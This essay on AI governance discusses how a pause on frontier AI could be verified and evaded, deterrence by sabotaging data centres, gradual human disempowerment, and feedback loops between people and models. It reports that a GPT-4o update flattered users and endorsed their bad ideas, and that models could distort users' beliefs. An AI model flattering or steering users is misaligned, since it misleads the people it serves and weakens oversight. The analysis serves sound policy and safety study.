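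A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so governments could record where each one goes. These records would be least reliable for chips sold before tracking began and for smuggled chips. If a country had five million chips and inspectors accounted for 98% of them, the other 100,000 would be enough for a large secret project.

**Power use.** If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling and other equipment, those 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a grid operator. But 5,000 chips need only seven megawatts, about as much as an ordinary factory. Power use also doesn't reveal what the chips are doing, since a data centre that switches from serving customers to forbidden research may draw as much electricity as before.

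**Inspections of data centres.** On-site inspectors can check what the chips are running if the records haven't been falsified. Amodei and Altman both proposed such inspections in September, according to Brakel, who welcomed the idea but warned governments not to shield companies from liability in return. Inspectors from a rival country could also be spies. Hardware that confirms what a chip is doing without revealing the code might solve this, but much work remains, and Brakel has called for more investment in it.

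**Whistleblowers.** Employees can reveal things that counting chips can't, such as a secret project's purpose or a new algorithm that needs less computing power. Suppose 200 people know about a breach and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 87%. If AI does most of the research and only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%. Automation therefore weakens this check, and it also makes a breach more dangerous. Legal protection helps only where courts are independent of whoever ordered the breach.

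These methods work better together, because a developer that cheated would have to hide the chips, the electricity and the staff at once. They also have to detect violations quickly. A developer that broke a pause the day after a quarterly inspection could go undetected for three months, which is as long as the best closed models' entire lead over open-weight ones. Continuous monitoring would avoid that delay, but companies would have to accept it before a crisis.

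All the methods that rely on hardware become less useful as software improves, because a secret project then needs fewer chips.

### A treaty or a threat

In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of outside researchers' estimate for GPT-4. It would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations under monitoring.

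Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep it in a registered and monitored facility. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the limit of 10^24 calculations, so a cheat would need to link many small, unregistered clusters. Because better software could make the permitted runs more powerful, the treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to check. People could keep using existing models that are considered safe.

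*Superintelligence Strategy*, also from 2025, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence instead. If one country tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, others would sabotage its project, first through spying and cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres, so the country would expect this and hold back. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the major powers are already in this position.

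| | MIRI's treaty | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| What it would stop | Large training runs and dangerous research everywhere | One country's attempt to gain dominance |
| Whose consent it needs | The United States and China first, then others | Nobody's |
| What governments must be able to see | Chips, how people use them, and research | A rival's project, before it succeeds |
| What a false alarm could cause | An unnecessary inspection or dispute | An attack on another country's data centre |

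Deterrence can start without an agreement. In the pause game, it makes a cheat less likely to win, as verification does. But a government has to recognise the dangerous project in time, and a research loop that speeds up inside existing data centres may look the same from outside as one that doesn't. Sabotage may also fail to destroy every copy of the weights.

Mistakes would be far more serious under deterrence than under a treaty. If two governments each had a 2% chance per year of misreading an ordinary project and attacking it, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be about one third. Deterrence also wouldn't slow companies that stayed below whatever level provoked an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to remain competitive in AI, so the investment loop would continue.

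The treaty would slow everyone, but it has much greater drawbacks. It would end most frontier development, and its drafters acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist. It also relies partly on threats, because members would need some way to stop a country that refused to join. Verification alone can't keep an agreement in force, as the missile treaty showed when the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

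### What companies and governments have agreed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the most specific commitment so far. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it in September, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

In December the companies set deadlines for their voluntary pledges. Each will form a team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and by the same day each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*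 that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

These commitments don't slow any developer down, but they could make a later pause easier, because auditors who already know a company's systems could check whether it had paused. For that, the companies would have to let the auditors track computing power as well as model safety, and share the results with rivals or a government.

On 21 September, leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada and Singapore, but nobody from the United States or China. They want mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards,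 enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Such an institution could supply the common trigger that Anthropic's proposal lacks, although the appeal only calls for states to meet and sets no threshold. Two days later, heads of AI companies, including Amodei, asked the UN to regulate AI, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. Trump and Xi Jinping made the decision at a summit in Washington in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel could help a government find out whether a rogue system was an accident or an attack, which would make the mistakes that threaten deterrence less likely.

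When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The understanding covers military uses of AI, so it would not restrict the research loop even if both sides kept to it.

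American companies also face a legal obstacle at home. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the public exchange after Amodei's essay was part of an illegal agreement to slow down. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone and asked the government to support a global effort.

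The plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down by agreement, which the pause game requires, but not to a company slowing down by itself. A court would have to decide whether public statements of support amount to an agreement, but the risk of a lawsuit may already discourage the detailed talks that a verified pause would need. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them.

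A law ordering every developer to slow down would remove the need for a private agreement. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But Chinese companies would still need a reason to stop.

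## Dependence on AI and how far it can be undone

People could keep handing work to existing models even if every developer paused work on new ones. Each handover may be sensible, but people lose practice at the work they hand over, which makes the next handover more likely. This loop can run without a rogue system or an intelligence explosion, so limits on AI research would do little to stop it.

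### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the best-known account of where such a loop could lead:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
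3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Losses spread between systems. A rich company can buy political influence, for example, and then use it to become richer.
6. In the end, people may be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to secure their own survival.

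The second premise is the least familiar, because no society has ever done without human labour. Governments need officials who carry out orders, soldiers who fight and workers who pay taxes, and all of them can refuse. Suppose a general strike could stop 60% of a country's production before automation but only 5% afterwards. Workers may still have the right to strike, but the government has much less reason to negotiate. If it then passes laws that weaken workers further, they will be less able to get those laws repealed.

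The closest existing comparison is with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, wrongly lists both countries with Venezuela among states where most people live in abject poverty. Oil wealth is better evidence that people can lose influence than that they will be poor. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so strong institutions can survive a shift to oil revenue, although Norway still needs its people to work.

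Automation can also stop a government from hearing complaints. From 2016, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used a crude automated calculation, not modern AI, to demand money from welfare recipients, who had to prove they didn't owe it. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that complaints would have ended a manual version much sooner. Nobody can test that, and officials also ignored legal warnings from people. The government abandoned the method in 2019 after court challenges and announced A$721 million in refunds the next year. Courts and lawyers could correct the scheme because they didn't depend on it. Gradual disempowerment would be harder to correct because it would weaken many institutions at once.

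### Whether owners and voters would keep control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that someone would still be in charge if AI systems did what their owners wanted. Wages might disappear, but AI's owners would receive the income from it, and AI could invest that income for them. People with money would still decide which films and news to pay for, and heads of government would still give orders. On this view, the danger is that a few owners, executives and officials end up with nearly all the power. The essay guesses that a world in which everyone loses power despite technically aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

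There are several replies. Property is worth something only while a state enforces it. If AI produces most culture, it will shape what consumers want as well as supply it. An AI system may obey a ministry or company without serving any particular person in it. Formal powers can also outlast real ones. In Britain, for example, the government collects taxes in the name of a king who has no say in how it spends them. The British example is weaker than it looks, however, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious at the time.

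The objection is convincing against the claim that obedient AI would disempower everyone. But most people own little capital and hold no high office, so they would lose control even if humanity as a whole did not. The people able to reverse the change would be those who had gained from it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also expects a slow process to leave time to respond, with AI's help. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds that disempowerment scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest, political conflict and people's resistance to being pushed around. He expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause upheaval before the technology does, much as a rumour can cause a bank run. His historical comparisons show that societies push back, but not how strongly they would push back against AI. Strikes, votes and boycotts also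 work best early, because Kulveit and colleagues expect them to weaken.

Early signs of dependence might appear in how people use AI now. *Who's in Charge? (2026)* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the model could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against them. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for this, but users rated conversations more favourably when the potential was greater. The paper argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams win business while their human members defer to AI, important work could drift away from human values even though people still appear to be doing it.

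### When models learn from the people they influence

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's next model then learns from the result. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, proved that repeated retraining settles if

ε < γ/β

Here ε (epsilon) measures how much the data shift when the model changes, β (beta) measures how strongly the training signal responds to such shifts, and γ (gamma) measures how sharply error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the loop's gain.

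One of their examples, about a biased coin, works like the simple loop in the first section. The same loop can be shown with schools. Suppose that without any predictions, 60% of pupils at one school and 40% at another would pass an exam. A model predicts both rates, and teachers adjust their expectations. For each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50%, the actual pass rate ends up 0.3 points higher or lower than it would have been without predictions. The first model predicts 60% for the better school, and the rate becomes 63%. The next model predicts 63%, and the rate becomes 63.9%. Over further rounds, the prediction and the pass rate both settle at about 64.3%.

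The model is now perfectly accurate, but it has widened the gap between the schools from 20 points to nearly 29. Designing it to account for its own influence could make matters worse. If it were designed only to minimise its average squared error, it would predict 75% and push the real rate up to 67.5%, because lopsided outcomes are easier to predict.

Retraining may never settle if people react against the predictions. Drivers who hear that a road will be clear may all take it. The next forecast then predicts a jam, so they all stay away. Even when εβ/γ is below the threshold, settling can be slow. By Perdomo and colleagues' formula, getting 100 times closer to the stable point takes at most about 7 rounds when εβ/γ is 0.3, but can take about 46 when it is 0.9.

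The proof requires the model's error to curve upwards everywhere, like the inside of a bowl, and the error of the neural networks behind language models doesn't. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the guarantee disappears if any one assumption fails. Retraining a language model might still settle, but this theorem can't show that it will. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) found that retraining settles in a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. Keeping old data also helps when models train on other models' output.

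*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants that tested a loop between people and models. In one, 50 people briefly saw sets of twelve faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. They chose "sad" 53% of the time, although the sets were balanced. A neural network trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time. New participants chose "sad" about 50% of the time at first, and this rose to about 56% while they were seeing the network's answers.

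One trip around the loop thus turned a bias of about 3 percentage points into one of about 6. If every round doubled the bias, the loop's gain would be about 2, but the experiment tested only one round, and a bias can't keep doubling when answers are capped at 100%. Seeing other people's answers did not have this effect. In another experiment, an accurate algorithm made participants more accurate, so an algorithm's influence can also correct mistakes.

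### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, asked whether such a loop could fix false beliefs in a whole population. In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone makes noisy measurements, the AI combines people's beliefs, and people then treat its answer as independent evidence. They are partly hearing their own opinions again, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The AI learns from their new confidence and passes it on. The group is certain to miss the truth if

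(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. With 100 people, it is enough for both values to be slightly above 0.1. Below the threshold, new measurements eventually correct the group. Above it, the repeated evidence grows exponentially while the new evidence grows only steadily, so early errors win.

Qiu and colleagues point out that people and models may give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so lock-in may not be almost inevitable for an AI system with a million users, even though the formula seems to imply that it is. Fact-checking and other sources of knowledge also work against lock-in, but it is not yet known how strongly.

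Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy held an opinion on a contested topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read all their opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the opinion scale. This shows that the mechanism can work in language, but the copies had instructions on how far to trust the authority and received no new evidence about the world.

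Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a set of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models over a year. They measured how varied the users' ideas were on morality, politics and religion. They then checked whether the trend changed suddenly when a new model version replaced an old one, since most other influences change gradually.

On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches that could be examined. But over the whole year, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. An analysis of the most active 1% of users found negative effects on all six measures, but only two of them were statistically significant.

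Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version may have suited different tasks or attracted different users, which could explain a drop even if the model had learned nothing from earlier conversations. People can also express a narrower range of ideas without holding a false belief that nobody can correct. The study gives companies a reason to run controlled experiments, which they could do far more easily than outsiders.

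### Whether lost skills come back

People can correct a model's mistakes only if they still know enough to recognise them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% during the three months after.

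The decline is worrying because it involved experts and real patients, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The centres also did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so a heavier workload may explain part of the decline.

Randomised trials give stronger evidence about people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI during practice, but 17% lower when everyone took an exam unaided. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss.

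In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant didn't finish significantly faster on average, and they later scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without one. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write the code.

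Taking the tool away therefore does not immediately restore performance. None of these studies followed people for months afterwards to see whether practice would bring the skill back, and the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations. Older research on pilots suggests that the answer depends on the skill. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying was mostly intact but that they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

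People usually relearn a skill faster than they learned it the first time, but someone who never had it must learn it from scratch. If 5% of a hospital's experienced doctors leave each year and their replacements have always relied on AI, half of the doctors who learned to work without AI will be gone in under 14 years. Before then, the hospital can bring back the old method with refresher courses, but once all of those doctors have gone, it has to find teachers elsewhere.

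### Two reversals at OpenAI

OpenAI has twice withdrawn a version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update that turned out to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI's account, attributes this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the update was slightly off, but test results looked good and trial users seemed to like it. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

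On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who described the model as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It did so on 13 February despite further protests. By then, plaintiffs in several lawsuits had blamed the model for worsening users' mental health crises.

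| | The flattering update | GPT-4o itself |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use before OpenAI first withdrew it | 3 days | 15 months |
| Replacement | The previous version of the same model | GPT-5, which had a different manner |
| Users' reaction | Most complaints were about the update | Many wanted the old model back |
| Time needed to complete the withdrawal | About a day | Six months, including a retreat |

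The technical task was similar both times because OpenAI controlled the servers. The first reversal was easy because people had not had time to form habits, friendships or working routines around the update, and a familiar version was available to replace it. By August, users had spent more than a year adapting to GPT-4o, and a more capable model did not replace what they valued. The second removal succeeded after most people had moved to other models and OpenAI had given the rest two weeks' notice. Even then, if OpenAI had 500 million daily users, the 0.1% still using GPT-4o would be half a million people.

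Neither reversal undid what had already happened. Restoring the earlier version in April, for example, could not undo decisions people had made based on flattering advice. A reversal could also be harder than these two were, because OpenAI was removing one chatbot while offering another. An authority that had to stop using AI altogether would have nothing similar to switch to.

### Safeguards against dependence

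Not everyone needs to be able to do everything that AI does. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For? (2026)* compares this to democracy, in which citizens delegate lawmaking but must still be able to understand, criticise and replace their representatives. With AI, some people would need to be able to build the systems and others to interpret them. People affected by a decision would need to be able to challenge it, and institutions would need to be able to revise it.

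One way to preserve such abilities is to have staff regularly work without AI. American aviation regulators encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often for this reason. This works only if the practice covers the skills most likely to fade, such as diagnosing an unusual failure, and if employers will pay for it. As with human review of AI research, the relative delay grows as AI gets faster. If staff do 10% of a job by hand and AI does the rest 50 times faster, the job takes nearly six times as long as with full automation, so competitors that skip the practice will have lower costs until something goes wrong.

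A manual fallback also needs enough capacity. Chin and colleagues use the term "requisite variety" for a system's capacity to deal with the obstacles it faces. If the welfare ministry from the first section kept 20 of its 100 caseworkers, it could handle about a fifth of its cases by hand and would have to decide beforehand which cases to handle first. It could also plan a cruder substitute, such as repeating last month's payments until the system returned. This would lead to some mistakes but require hardly any of the lost expertise. Only a rehearsal with the AI switched off would show whether either plan worked.

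Making it easy to change supplier would protect the ministry if one company failed, raised its prices or had to withdraw a dangerous model. The EU's Data Act, which has mostly applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to remove obstacles to switching. But easy switching helps only if another supplier has spare capacity and a model without the same fault. It doesn't reduce dependence on AI in general, and it wouldn't help if governments had to stop all the leading models at once.

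Measures of human influence could show when such safeguards were becoming urgent. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital. *Memetic Capture (2026)* proposes an index for culture that combines how much people produce, how far they control what gets recommended, how much of their social time they spend with other people, and how varied AI's output is. The last part is

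diversity = min(1, variety of AI output / variety of human output)

with variety measured as entropy, which is highest when output is spread evenly over many categories. If human culture were spread evenly over 16 traditions and AI output over 4, the score would be 0.5. If AI covered all 16 evenly, it would be 1, even if people had stopped making anything, so this part means little without the others.

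The measure of control over recommendations has a different weakness, because it counts human oversight as meaningful only if people overrule the algorithm more often than a set minimum. An editor would fail by rightly agreeing with a good algorithm but pass by overruling it at random. Sienicki and Sienicki describe human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but only as conceptual shorthand, and the scale doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people. A national average could therefore stay high while most people lost influence.

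*Position* recommends taxing AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Taxing early makes sense, but the tax would give the state an income that doesn't depend on people's work, which is the problem with oil revenue. Governments would have to bind themselves to share the money. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend had to compete with other state spending.
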